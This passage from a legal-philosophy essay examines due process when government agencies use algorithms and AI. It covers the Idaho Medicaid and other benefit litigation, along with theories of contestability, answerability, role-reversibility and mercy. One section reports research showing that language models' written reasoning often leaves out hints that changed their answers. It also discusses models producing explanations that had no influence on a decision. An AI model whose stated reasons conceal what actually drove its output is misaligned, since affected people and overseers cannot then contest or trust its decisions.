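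A federal judge blocked the cuts, and in 2015 an appeals court upheld a wider order covering everyone in the program (Willamette Law Online, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2015). The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) then examined the software. The state had started with records of 3,512 people but built the formula from only 733, because so many records had errors or gaps. State officials estimated that the budget was inadequate for 10% to 15% of participants, but they had never checked the actual number. Before the state abolished reconsideration, staff had raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed. This suggests that reconsideration was useful, although 62% is not an overall error rate, since people with bad budgets were probably more likely to ask for a review.

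The remaining ways to challenge a budget were weak. A manager could raise a budget only if the person's health and safety required it, and the officer at the later hearing on a person's care plan could not change the budget. Judge Lynn Winmill held that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights" and ordered substantial new safeguards, according to *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho. The ACLU represented the participants.

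The state agreed in 2016 to develop a new system. It considered a commercial assessment whose publisher did not let Medicaid recipients see the manual. Lutz (2023) reported in *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* that another judge ruled that year that the state must give the manual to people who needed it for an appeal or find a different assessment. The judge wrote that keeping the manual from them even during an appeal "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process," as quoted by the ACLU of Idaho. In a 2025 order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho noted that the two sides were still choosing a budget tool with a court-appointed expert's help, and that the participants wanted the court to hold the state in contempt. The participants had won nearly every ruling, which protected their old budgets, but after almost a decade the state still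 had no acceptable replacement.

Three other states lost similar disputes. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities whose Medicaid funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a secret algorithm. She could no longer stay in her family home. The court agreed with her due process claim because the contractor had not disclosed the factors the algorithm used or explained her individual result.

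In 2016, Arkansas began using software instead of nurses' judgement to set disabled people's hours of home care, and many lost hours. In 2017, the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order protecting the people who had sued, because the state had probably broken its own law on public notice of new rules. The case therefore supports Citron's point about rulemaking more directly than it supports a constitutional right to contest decisions. The litigation also uncovered a mistake in how the software handled cerebral palsy.

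Michigan's fraud software, which had a 93% error rate, sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people had stopped checking and treated a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that people whose money the state had taken could seek damages for violations of their due process rights under the state constitution. The state later settled for $20 million.

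None of these governments had shown that its system was accurate, and several plainly were not. The cases therefore do not settle whether a secret but reliable program would violate due process. They also do not settle whether it matters that a machine decided, because the judges could object to the secrecy and the errors without reaching that question. People also took part in some of the decisions. Idaho's assessors were human, and Houston's school board approved dismissals.

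### Garrett's case for interpretable systems

Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, thinks the existing rules are good enough if courts apply them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Procedural Due Process* (2025), he argues that government owes the same notice and hearing when it delegates a decision to AI as when an official makes it. A "black box" system, which does not reveal how it reaches its results, cannot satisfy this duty. In Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026), he writes, "A black box system offers no notice." He wants governments to use interpretable systems, which set out the factors behind each result and their weights.

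Suppose a scorecard starts every claimant with 20 points and requires 40 for an award. It adds 15 points if she cannot stand for more than two hours and 10 if she has been in hospital in the past year, and subtracts 8 for a year without work that has no medical explanation. The woman whose illness the software misread would score 37 and lose. If she could see the scorecard, she would know that removing the 8-point deduction would raise her score to 45, and that she needed to prove her year without work had a medical explanation.

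Opening a system to inspection can also reveal faults that affect other people. The Volokh Conspiracy's *System Errors and Due Process*, a post in a series by Garrett, describes a program that New York's medical examiner used to interpret mixtures of DNA. The government kept the code secret until a federal judge ordered it disclosed. Outside experts then found serious flaws, and the office stopped using the program. Garrett also wants agencies to test their systems and publish error rates, so he does not rely only on individual challenges.

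The right to contest a decision often comes too late to give much protection. Garrett discusses Francisco Arteaga, whom police arrested for robbery after a facial recognition system matched his picture to surveillance footage. Arteaga won an order for information about how the system worked, but he spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial while he fought for it.

Garrett rejects many writers' assumption that interpretability reduces accuracy, citing research showing that interpretable systems perform as well as black boxes. Those writers argue that more powerful programs are harder to understand. If they were right, the accuracy and contestability views would often lead to different choices of software. Garrett's position is most plausible where a case depends on a short list of recorded facts, as in many bail decisions. A disability file may contain hundreds of pages of doctors' notes,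 which a scorecard cannot process. A language model could read them and fill in the scorecard, but most of the difficulty is in interpreting the notes, and the claimant would then have to contest the model's interpretation.

Idaho's experience shows that interpretability is also not enough. Its software added and subtracted fixed sums, which is about as interpretable as a program can be, but people still could not find out why their budgets had fallen, because the state would not tell them. Publishing a weight does not justify it either. The woman whose budget lost $3,190.68 because of her age could check the subtraction, but she would need a different kind of argument, and perhaps a different forum, to dispute whether her age should count for that much.

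### Must the stated reasons be the real ones?

Language models can write a clear, individual explanation for almost any decision. An agency could keep using an opaque algorithm to decide cases and have a language model write the letters explaining the decisions. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher John Tasioulas raises four worries about machine explanations, the last of which bears directly on this arrangement. He is writing about programs that would replace appeal judges, but the worries also apply to benefits decisions.

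An explanation may be unavailable, either because the owner keeps it secret or because the system's designers do not understand its results. If there is one, it may be too technical for an ordinary person to follow. Even an explanation that people can follow may describe only a correlation when the person needs a justification. Tasioulas gives the example of a program that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture. It was usually right, but snow is no reason to call an animal a wolf. Finally, a program may offer what Tasioulas calls a kind of "fool's gold", a proper legal justification that played no part in producing the decision.

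Volokh, who would evaluate an AI judge by its written opinions, responds to the last worry. He asks the AI only for reasons that support its result, not for an explanation of why it reached that result. If the reasons are sound, the result is legally correct, and it is hard to see what more the losing side could want. Human judges may also decide on instinct and find their reasons afterwards.

Whether this reply works depends on what happens when someone rebuts the stated reason. Suppose a program refuses a claimant because people in her postcode rarely qualify, and a second program generates an explanation that her medical evidence is too thin. She sends in three more reports. If the agency must then decide on the medical evidence, she will win, and the use of her postcode will have done her little lasting harm. But if the agency simply runs the first program again, it will refuse her again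 because of her postcode, and the second program will generate another reason that had no influence on the result. For the purposes of a challenge, the stated reasons therefore need to control the outcome from then on, even if they did not cause the first decision.

American law already tends to support this view. *Goldberg* requires a decision-maker to indicate the evidence "he relied on", and in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943) the Supreme Court held that judges must assess an agency's order on the grounds the agency acted on. The *Chenery* rule is part of administrative law, so it does not settle what due process requires.

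Supporting reasons can also conceal a bias that no single challenge would expose, because many files contain enough evidence for either result. A program that disfavoured one postcode could refuse borderline claimants there, award benefits to otherwise identical claimants elsewhere, and write a sound letter to all of them. Each refusal would be upheld on appeal. Only a comparison of many cases would reveal the postcode's influence, and an individual claimant cannot see other people's files. Volokh's test would also miss the bias if the readers saw one opinion at a time.

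Researchers have tested how often language models' stated reasoning leaves out what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tested models without hints. They asked whether one thing was larger than another, also asked the reverse, and looked for systematic contradictions backed by plausible arguments. The rate of such contradictions ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 13% for GPT-4o mini.

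The same Claude model did badly on one test and very well on the other, so no single figure describes how far its reasons can be trusted. All of these models are now old, but an agency could still use the method. It could change one fact in a file, such as the postcode, and see whether the decision changes. If the decision changes and the letter never mentions the postcode, the letter is misleading.

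### Could a program hear the appeal?

The five requirements for a challenge do not include a human reviewer. A program that reads the claimant's evidence, responds to her argument and has the power to reverse the refusal would meet them. It might meet some of them better than an official would, because it could hear the appeal on the day she files it, at night and in her own language. This matters to people who cannot take time off work or afford a lawyer. Such a program would offer claimants more than Idaho's human hearing officers did, because those officers could not change a budget.

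A second copy of the program that refused her would not be an adequate reviewer. In Colorado, a separate program that checked decisions against the statute might have detected that the statute did not contain the limits that caused cancer patients to lose Medicaid. It might also have been more likely to report this than a hearing officer who assumed that the computer was right. An agency could test such a program by planting known errors in test files, some in the facts and some in the rules, and counting how many the program corrected. Landau and colleagues recommend testing a system's appeal features on realistic cases before anyone depends on them.

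Such a test could cover only errors the testers thought of. A claimant may have an argument that nobody anticipated, for instance that two regulations conflict in her unusual circumstances. Officials miss arguments like this too, so the program has to be compared with real hearing officers. If it did as well as they do on new arguments, a supporter of the contestability view would have no reason to reject the automated appeal. Anyone who still objected would be relying on the human-decision view.

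### Is a challenge worth having if the decision is right?

The arguments for contestation so far are mostly that it catches mistakes. If that is its only value, the contestability view is a version of the accuracy view that focuses on errors agencies cannot find by themselves. The Houston opinion quotes the Supreme Court as saying that procedure also serves to give the individual "a feeling that the government has dealt with him fairly."

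Feelings are an awkward basis for a constitutional right because a government can easily produce them. A courteous hearing before an officer with no power to change the decision might satisfy many people. Waldman (2019), in *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making*, cites Tom Tyler's finding that people are more willing to accept an authority's decisions when they have had a chance to be heard, and worries that organisations will exploit it. He argues that companies turn procedures such as audits and checklists to their own ends, making a harmful system look legitimate. He wants independent experts to test the code for fairness and equality, and governments to reject any system that fails. This is a good objection to empty procedures, but it has less force against an appeal that regularly changes results.

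Crawford and Schultz (2014), in *Big Data and Due Process*, seem to offer a reason to value contestation apart from correcting errors. They propose that people should be able to see and contest the judgements that private companies make from their data, and they say these judgements can do harm whether or not they are accurate. Their best-known example is the retailer Target, which worked out from customers' purchases which of them were pregnant. But the harm there came from the company knowing something private, and a customer who really was pregnant could not prove the prediction wrong. She would need a right to stop the prediction rather than a right to contest it.

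A better reason is that the correctly refused claimant in the running case could use an explanation. If she learned that she was refused because she could still stand for three hours a day, she would know to apply again if her condition got worse. She could also look for other help, or ask her representative in Congress to change a definition she thought too strict. Tasioulas adds that reasons can assure a person that the decision-maker considered her arguments, even though they failed. She loses all this when she is refused without an explanation, even if the refusal is correct.

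However, these benefits come mostly from being given reasons, and much less from the power to get the decision changed. An agency might use a program that explains every refusal truthfully and has never been wrong, and therefore allow no appeals. Anyone who finds this acceptable values contestation for the information it provides and its effect on errors, and has little left to dispute with the accuracy view. Objecting to it requires explaining why a person should be able to argue against a decision when no argument could improve it.

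## The view that an answerable person must decide

Even if the agency's program were never wrong, the claimant in the running example could complain that nobody had listened to her. Supporters of the human-decision view must explain why that matters. They must also explain why the listener should be a person, since a program can take in evidence and reply to it.

### The dignitary theory

According to the dignitary theory, fair procedure has value because it respects the person, whatever its effect on outcomes. Mashaw did much to start the search for such a theory in American administrative law. In 1976, the year of *Mathews*, he complained that the Supreme Court had treated accuracy as the "sole purpose" of procedure, and so had weighed only the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions. Huq quotes this complaint and notes that Mashaw thought dignity should count too.

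The inequality used for the accuracy view shows what he was objecting to. If a hearing never changes a result, p₀ equals p₁, the left side is zero, and the government never owes the hearing, however little it costs. A dignitary version would add a term, D, for the value of treating the claimant with respect:

(p₀ − p₁) × L + D > C

In the earlier example, a hearing after a software decision cost $500 and prevented errors worth $200, so the government would owe the hearing if D were more than $300. Nobody knows how to measure D. Someone who thinks that the government owes everyone respect might also refuse to include D in the sum, because a high enough cost could then always outweigh it.

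Mashaw wrote in a 1981 article on the quest for a dignitary theory that people need to explain and justify their actions, and that losing the chance to do so "denies our self-worth." In his 1978 treatise, the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe distinguished the right to be heard and told why from any right to a different outcome. He thought that treating someone as a person rather than a thing meant at least consulting them about what would happen to them. Frank Michelman, another constitutional scholar, argued in 1977 that people may want to learn why an official is treating them badly, and to take part in the decision, even if they cannot change the outcome.

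Courts and agencies make mistakes, yet officials expect people to accept even decisions that those people believe, perhaps rightly, to be wrong. Lawrence Solum's *Procedural Justice* (2004) argues that officials can claim this authority only over people who had a chance to take part. Solum thought the case for participation was "not reducible" to its effects on accuracy or cost. His argument also covers the correctly refused claimant, because she cannot know whether her refusal is one of the software's 400 errors.

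These writers do not settle who has to listen to the claimant. If a program counts as consulting her when it reads her evidence and answers her arguments, the automated appeal satisfies the dignitary theory. Objecting to the automated appeal on dignitary grounds then requires the further premise that only a person can show her respect.

Huq doubts that premise. He finds "dignity" too ambiguous to be very useful, since one philosopher uses it for the basic capabilities that every human life needs and another for the idea that nobody ranks below anybody else. Neither meaning obviously applies to algorithms. He adds that a human hearing can be humiliating. In a crowded welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may go through someone's failings in public and judge them in a few minutes, perhaps out of dislike or prejudice. A claimant who has to describe her incontinence or depression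 might well prefer to tell a program. Huq suspects that the wish for a human listener is "little more than an aesthetic preference", which the next generation may not share.

This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that human attention is always respectful, but it does not show that respectful human attention has no special value. An agency could also reduce the problem by training its officials and holding hearings in private. Huq admits that he has no complete answer to the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan, who argued that the law's moral claim on citizens depends on their taking part as responsible equals. Huq is just not convinced that a state needs each person's participation to be legitimate.

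### Answering for one decision

Tasioulas offers a reason why the decision-maker should be a person. He begins with a "thin" account of the rule of law, which concerns the form of laws and not whether they are good. Laws must be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and fairly stable, and officials must apply them as announced. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

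1. The rule of law mainly serves rational autonomy, which is the capacity to step back from one's desires and habits, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on the resulting judgement. Someone who knows the benefit rules can take them into account when deciding whether to give up a job, but only if officials really apply those rules.
2. A judge exercises the same capacity. She commits herself to the law as a source of reasons, to making her decisions match it, and to this particular decision as what the law requires.
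3. Because she has made these commitments, she can take responsibility for the decision, and the losing side and the public can hold her answerable for it.
4. An AI system cannot stand back and consider whether to accept the law or apply it faithfully. It therefore makes no commitments and is not answerable.
5. It is valuable in itself to have an answerable person decide one's case, so replacing her with a machine loses something even if the machine follows the law just as often.

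The last step is the most controversial. Tasioulas supports it by pointing out that people can value a judge taking responsibility even when they strongly disagree with the decision, and that some want their day in court even though they expect to lose. He also mentions the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even when they knew an algorithm might make fewer errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. These preferences show that people want an answerable judge, but don't establish that they are right to want one. Volokh, who would assess AI judges by the opinions they write, thinks a judge's oath and sense of responsibility matter only because they help produce sound results.

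If a losing party asked a judge who always decides correctly for her reasons, and she said they were no concern of his, many people would think she had treated him badly. If Volokh is right, she has done nothing wrong unless her attitude leads to mistakes or harms confidence in the courts. The example involves neither, so it favours Tasioulas, although it more clearly supports a duty to give reasons than a duty to have a human judge.

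One objection to the fourth step is that people choose the software, its data and its settings, and can answer for those choices. Tasioulas agrees that they can, but he thinks answering for a system differs from answering for one decision. The official who introduced the agency's software owes an explanation to the 10,000 claimants as a group. She could say that it cut the error rate from 12% to 4%. An official who decided the claim herself could say that she read the doctor's report and concluded that the claimant could stand for three hours.

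The difference is clearest when the decision is wrong. If the claimant turns out to be one of the 400, the official who introduced the software can express regret and truthfully add that she would make the same choice again. An official who misread the doctor's report has to admit that she got this claimant's case wrong. Tasioulas calls the second kind of answerability "more direct and personal", and a claimant who wants someone to acknowledge a mistake in her case has good reason to want that kind.

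Tasioulas also values what he calls reciprocity. Citizens use the law to guide their conduct, officials use the same law to judge it, and each side treats the other as capable of acting on reasons. In a trial, the parties argue that they followed the law, and the judge shows in her reasons that she considered their arguments. Tasioulas compares this with Plato's description in the *Laws* of two kinds of doctor. The doctor who treats free citizens asks about the illness, explains it, learns from the patient and gets his consent before prescribing. The doctor who treats slaves works by trial and error, explains nothing and hurries to the next patient.

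Both of Plato's doctors are human, so the comparison also counts against a caseworker who has five minutes for each file. Tasioulas accepts that real judges often fall short, but replies that human judging at least makes answerability and reciprocity possible. This is a modest benefit for a claimant whose official paid no attention, though it helps the agency's future claimants more if complaints about inattentive officials can lead to better officials.

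### How much is answerability worth?

Tasioulas does not rule out letting machines decide cases. He thinks the values he describes must be weighed against greater consistency and lower cost, and that the answer will vary with the area of law, the stakes and the resources available. He also concedes that reciprocity can lose much or all of its value if officials' decisions regularly depart from the law.

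That concession matters in the running case, where going back to the staff would cost $800 a claim in extra mistakes. Someone who prefers the staff must therefore think that an answerable decision is worth more to the average claimant than that $800 plus whatever else the staff cost. Many people who apply for disability benefits because they cannot work would probably prefer the better chance of a correct decision.

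Higher stakes make both answerability and accuracy more important. With a long prison sentence, for example, it matters more that somebody take responsibility for imposing it and that the defendant be guilty. The stakes alone therefore don't determine which should prevail. The size of the accuracy gap is probably a better guide. If the software made 11.9% of decisions wrongly instead of 4%, the extra errors would cost only $10 a claim, and a fairly small preference for an answerable official would be enough to outweigh them.

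The quality of the officials also matters. In *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, Justice Kristina Stern of the New South Wales Court of Appeal points out that where governments interfere with judges, a judge's stated reasons may not reflect everything that led to the decision. AI might then look better by comparison. She adds that the same governments could influence the AI's design, so its independence is no easier to guarantee than a judge's.

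### Can a machine decide for reasons?

Some of Tasioulas's premises are less secure now than when he gave the lecture behind his chapter in 2021. He mostly had in mind systems that classify cases by finding patterns in data. Current language models can also discuss a claimant's argument, explain why they gave one doctor's report more weight than another's, and change their conclusion when she points out a mistake.

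Language models can do much of the justifying that answerability requires, although the experiments described earlier found that their stated reasoning sometimes omits what influenced their answers. They are worse at commitment, since a model may defend a refusal in one conversation and abandon it in the next. An agency could keep the model's version fixed and treat its stated reasons as binding, but then the agency would be making the commitment for the model. Responsibility is harder still for a model. An official who has misread a medical report can be ashamed of it and accept a penalty. A program can produce an apology, but nobody can reliably tell whether the program feels any shame.

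Tasioulas based his doubts on a lack of rational autonomy. Even the more advanced AI that the computer scientist Stuart Russell anticipated would lack it, because such a system takes its goal as given, even if the goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. Today's models fit this description less well, because they can discuss whether a goal is worth pursuing and sometimes decline to pursue it. Whether this is autonomy or only resembles it is an open question. If a machine did have rational autonomy, Tasioulas's fourth step would fail and his argument would give no reason to exclude that machine.

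Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that no advance of this kind could make data-driven AI a suitable judge. He is willing to assume that its opinions match a good human judge's word for word, and even that it understands them. He objects that it reaches its decisions on the wrong kind of basis.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi asks us to imagine two judges who order a man named Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. One is a Martian who knows the position of every particle and uses physics to predict what a human judge would have printed. The other, the "syntax monster", makes the same prediction from statistical patterns in existing texts. If Tom asks why he has to pay, the Martian's true answer would be about particles, and the monster's would be about patterns of words. Neither answer is an attempt to justify the order, so Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom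 could reasonably leave with a chuckle. The printed opinion may contain excellent legal reasons, but the judge predicted those reasons and didn't base the decision on them. He thinks all data-driven AI works in essentially this way, by predicting what people would regard as correct.

He asks very little of human judges in comparison. A judge who says "there is a rule that requires this" meets his standard, even if she is mechanically applying a bad rule. He also accepts predictions where nobody needs a justification, so the monster could replace an economist who forecasts the market.

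Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that the basis of a decision matters even when the printed reasons are sound, because in many cases the law does not single out one right result. Several results may be defensible, and one of them is right partly because it came from a process we can defend in advance. A process that decides by reasons is easier to defend than one that decides by correlations. This argument suits a borderline disability claim better than the running case, whose claimant plainly falls outside the definition.

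The argument depends on describing people and machines at different levels. Ebrahimi Afrouzi rejects the objection that judges' decisions also come from physical processes in the brain, because he thinks we should look at their conscious reasoning instead. But he describes AI by its statistical processes. He defends the difference by saying philosophers widely agree that mental reasoning does not reduce to brain activity, whereas an algorithm's calculations do reduce to what happens in its circuits. A critic could reply that this defense assumes, without showing, that a language model's reasoning is nothing more than those calculations.

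A practical test would be to invent a benefit, give the program its rules, and see whether it applies them correctly. If the examiners then changed one rule and the program changed the right decisions in response, its results would depend on the rule. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could still say that the program was only predicting how a person would apply the rule. But it would be difficult to say what a person who follows rules mechanically does that the program does not, and his standard accepts such a person.

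His argument also has an odd consequence. Because he limits it to data-driven systems, it would apply to a language model that read the whole file but might not apply to a crude scorecard. A scorecard that subtracts eight points for an unexplained year without work, for example, follows a rule written by officials and does not have to predict what anyone would decide. Tasioulas would object to both systems. He accepts that older rule-based AI might be able to explain its decisions properly, but he thinks it would still not be answerable for them.

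### Should those who judge be open to judgement?

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human decisions on democratic grounds. They expect machines to make fewer errors as technology improves, so they look for an argument that does not depend on machine error. They propose that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement, a condition they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft lives under the same criminal law and could one day be the defendant, so the verdict is an act of self-government. A machine does not meet this condition because it cannot be put on trial or sent to prison.

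Role-reversibility works well in disability cases, because any official who decides claims could become ill and have to make one. It works badly in immigration cases. A judge who is a citizen cannot be deported, so human immigration judges fail the test if we apply it strictly. We could loosen the test by saying that the judge might have been born in another country. But the person facing deportation usually has no vote, so it would be strange to call the decision self-government.

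Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. For example, people who are subject to a rule may apply it less harshly to others. This helps guard against officials who would otherwise favour their own class, but a program has no class to favour, and an agency could test it for harshness directly. Role-reversibility could therefore be necessary only for human judges.

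Whether the reply succeeds depends on why role-reversibility matters. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson value it even if it does not improve decisions, so other ways of preventing harshness would not replace everything they care about. A better reply might be that citizens can govern themselves through the design of a program. If voters elect the legislators who authorise the program, and both voters and legislators are subject to its decisions, the people responsible for judging can still be judged. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would have to explain why this is not enough, and Tasioulas's distinction between answering for a system and answering for a decision would help them.

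The criminal jury is their main example. They claim that role-reversibility explains some of its central features and is among the best reasons to keep it, not that people created it for that purpose. The jury is much harder to explain in terms of answerability. Jurors deliberate in secret, normally give no reasons, and don't have to justify the verdict to anyone. Stern notes that the public accepts this "black box" decision-making, and suggests that the trouble with automated decisions may be that they lack a human and moral framework, rather than that they lack explanations. Ebrahimi Afrouzi regards juries as the one objection to his 2024 argument that may still need an answer. He suggests that each juror votes for a reason even if the jury as a whole gives none, or that only questions of law require such reasons, but he is not sure that either suggestion works.

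Tasioulas can say that a jury extends reciprocity to ordinary citizens. But anyone who supports juries and also insists on an answerable decision-maker must either treat the jury as an exception or give up part of what answerability means. This suggests that the human-decision view contains at least two separate ideas: that the decision-maker should have to explain the decision, and that she should be one of us. An examiner who writes a reasoned refusal can satisfy both, but a jury can satisfy only the second.

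### Mercy

A human judge can also let someone off. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. In a February 2026 lecture, Brennan-Marquez described justice as a matter of what people deserve and mercy as undeserved by definition, so that legal rules can never fully explain it (UConn School of Law, *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The law school says more cautiously in its summary that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than justice.

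A merciful judge responds to something about the person in front of her, so a program that shortened one prison sentence in a hundred at random would not be showing mercy. Tasioulas, who has defended mercy in other work, thinks that mercy follows reasons and that a legal rule can include some of them. For example, sentencing guidelines can treat an offender's repentance as a ground for leniency. If he is right, a program could look for signs of repentance and reduce the sentence when it found them. It might be worse than a judge at telling real repentance from a rehearsed speech, but that would be a problem of accuracy.

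Defenders of mercy could reply that its reasons are too varied to list in advance. A judge with no rule about funerals might still notice that a shoplifter has just buried her son. Nobody could write a complete code of mercy for this reason, but language models do not need one to recognise that a funeral matters. And if mercy is not based on reasons at all, two people in identical positions may get different sentences because one judge felt moved. Kahneman and his co-authors would call that difference noise, and the person with the longer sentence could fairly complain.

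A machine may be unable to forgive. When a judge who could impose the full penalty chooses not to, someone with authority over the offender has shown her kindness. A program could give her the same reduction without anyone showing her kindness. I doubt many prisoners would accept extra years in prison for this difference, but it would be a reason to prefer the judge if the sentences were the same.

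Huq objects that mercy is a poor basis for a right to a human decision because nobody is entitled to mercy. He adds that mercy has become rare even in criminal justice, where it fits best, and sees no reason to begin reviving it with algorithms. His first point is not quite decisive, because a person with no right to receive mercy can still have a right to ask somebody who can grant it, just as a job applicant may be entitled to consideration but not to the job.

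Mercy offers little help to the claimant in the running case. She does not meet the legal definition of disability, and the official deciding her claim would have no power to award benefits out of kindness. If officials had that power, the agency would need a way to decide which of the thousands of other people outside the definition to pay as well. The argument for mercy is stronger in sentencing, or when an agency decides whether to make a poor person repay benefits it paid by mistake.

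### Turning the view into a legal rule

Most of these writers explain why human decisions are valuable without saying exactly when the law should require them. Pasquale (2021), in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, proposes a rule. In all but the most trivial or routine disputes with the government, he thinks due process should guarantee four things:

- a chance to explain one's case;
- a judgement by a human decision-maker;
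- an explanation of that judgement;
- an appeal.

The contestability view already calls for a hearing, an explanation and an appeal. Pasquale finds support for some of this in *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), in which the Supreme Court held that a school must tell even a student facing a suspension of ten days or less what the charge is and, if he denies it, explain the evidence and let him give his side. Pasquale's main addition is a human judge. He concedes that, as far as he can tell, no highest court has decided whether due process requires one. He infers that it does because all the case law concerns people dealing with other people. This inference is weak because until recently only people could make these decisions, so the courts had no occasion to accept or reject a machine judge.

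Pasquale's better argument is that litigants should be able to plead their case to someone who can grasp "on a visceral level" what prison is like or what it means to lose the money they live on. Ebrahimi Afrouzi does not rely on this argument. A program with every fact about hunger would still never have been hungry, but a disability examiner may never have been hungry either, and many officials who have known hardship are strict with others. If visceral understanding matters because it leads to better decisions, an agency can check whether it does. If it matters for its own sake, we need to know how much of it an official must have, which Pasquale does not say.

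The exception for routine cases also needs to specify whether a case must be routine for the agency or for the claimant. Any one of the 10,000 disability claims is routine for the agency, but the decision may be the most important one of the claimant's year. Pasquale's examples suggest that he would judge by what the claimant stands to lose, since he thinks a person must decide whether to stop someone's disability benefits.

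Pasquale is particularly concerned that governments will persuade people to give up these rights. In his example, a state offers disability recipients an extra $20 a month if they let a program search their social media for signs that they can work. If the program finds that they can, their benefits stop and they cannot appeal. Pasquale thinks courts should refuse to enforce such a bargain, because poor people may accept it out of need. He draws on *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), in which the Supreme Court held that a state cannot limit the procedure for taking away a property right by writing the limit into the law that creates the right. The Court did not decide whether a person may sell the right to that procedure.

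The $20 offer is an easy case because it takes away the appeal as well as the human judge. Suppose instead that an agency lets each claimant choose between an official who takes a year and has a 12% chance of error, and software that decides the same day, has a 4% chance of error, and produces an explanation. Either decision can be appealed. A claimant who chooses the software is acting sensibly, and it would be odd to forbid that choice to protect her dignity. Pasquale could answer that agencies would soon make the human option so slow that nobody chose it. That is a serious risk, but a deadline for human decisions would address it more directly than a ban on choosing the software.

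### What the official would have to do

In the silent refusal, the claimant has no reasons and nobody to ask for them. A letter truthfully giving the reasons would resolve her complaint that nobody told her why. On the human-decision view, she would still have a complaint, because no person had concluded that she was not disabled. If a clerk had decided the claim and sent the same unexplained refusal, someone could answer for the decision, but the claimant could not reach the clerk. The agency would then have to make the clerk explain the decision, which it could do without changing who decides.

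In the automated appeal, the claimant has had a full opportunity to argue, and the second program has answered her. Pasquale would reject the arrangement because it includes no human judgement. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson have a similar reason to object, since neither program could need disability benefits. Tasioulas would count the lack of an answerable judge as a loss and ask whether the gain in accuracy outweighs it. Given the figures in the example, I think the gain probably does outweigh the loss, at least if an official is available to explain how the system works and to correct it when it fails.

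An official who signs a decision without reading the file adds little more than a human name. Pasquale cites *Morgan v. United States* (1936) for the principle that "the one who hears must be the one who decides", and an official who never opened the file has not heard the case. In Tasioulas's terms, she has not committed herself to the view that the law requires this refusal, because she has not formed a view about it. The same problem could arise when courts use AI to draft judgments. Stern describes reports that a Chinese system called Phoenix prepares drafts for judges to review and sign, and that courts have used it in over 15,000 cases, with an efficiency gain of nearly 40%. Those figures do not measure how closely the judges read the drafts.

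If the claimant asked the official why she signed, the official could say that relying on the software was responsible because it is wrong a third as often as her colleagues. That is a good reason to trust the system, and officials rely on laboratories and medical experts in much the same way. But it applies equally to each of the other 9,999 claims, so the claimant still doesn't learn what in her own file led to the refusal.

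To answer for this decision, the official would have to read the file, decide for herself whether the claimant meets the definition, and be free to override the software's result. At half an hour a file and $60 an hour, the reading would add only $30 to the cost of each claim. The harder problem is what she should do when she disagrees with the software. If she always defers to it, her judgement makes no difference to the claimant, but if she follows her own judgement, she will correct some of the software's mistakes and add some of her own.

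## Whether a correct outcome cures an unfair procedure

The claimant in the silent refusal does not meet the legal definition of disability, so she would not have received the benefits even from a careful official or after a fair hearing. If she sues over the missing reasons, the agency can answer that she has lost nothing. Chicago school officials made a similar argument to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Carey v. Piphus* (1978).

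### A dollar for a justified suspension

In January 1974, a high-school principal saw Jarius Piphus and another student outdoors, passing an irregularly shaped cigarette back and forth, and thought he smelled marijuana. The students denied smoking it, but the assistant principal imposed the usual 20-day suspension. Officials later met Piphus's family, but only to explain the suspension, not to determine whether he had broken the rule. At another school, a sixth-grader named Silas Brisco came to class wearing a small earring. His principal had banned boys from wearing earrings because he considered them a sign of gang membership. Brisco said his was a symbol of black pride, refused to take it off, and was also suspended for 20 days. Both students sued, and both returned to school before their suspensions ended.

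The trial court held that the schools had violated due process by suspending the students without a hearing, but it awarded no money because neither student had offered evidence of a loss. The appeals court thought the students were entitled to substantial damages for the violation itself, even if the suspensions were justified. The officials did not ask the Supreme Court to reconsider whether they had violated due process, so the justices only had to decide what damages the students could recover for the violation.

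Justice Powell, who had written the *Mathews* opinion two years earlier, thought the denial of a hearing might justify very little in damages. If the schools could prove that they would have suspended the students after a proper hearing, the students could recover nothing for the days they missed, because they would have missed them anyway. They could recover for distress only by proving that the lack of a hearing had caused it. Powell noted that a student upset that nobody believed him might have been just as upset if officials had disbelieved him after a full hearing.

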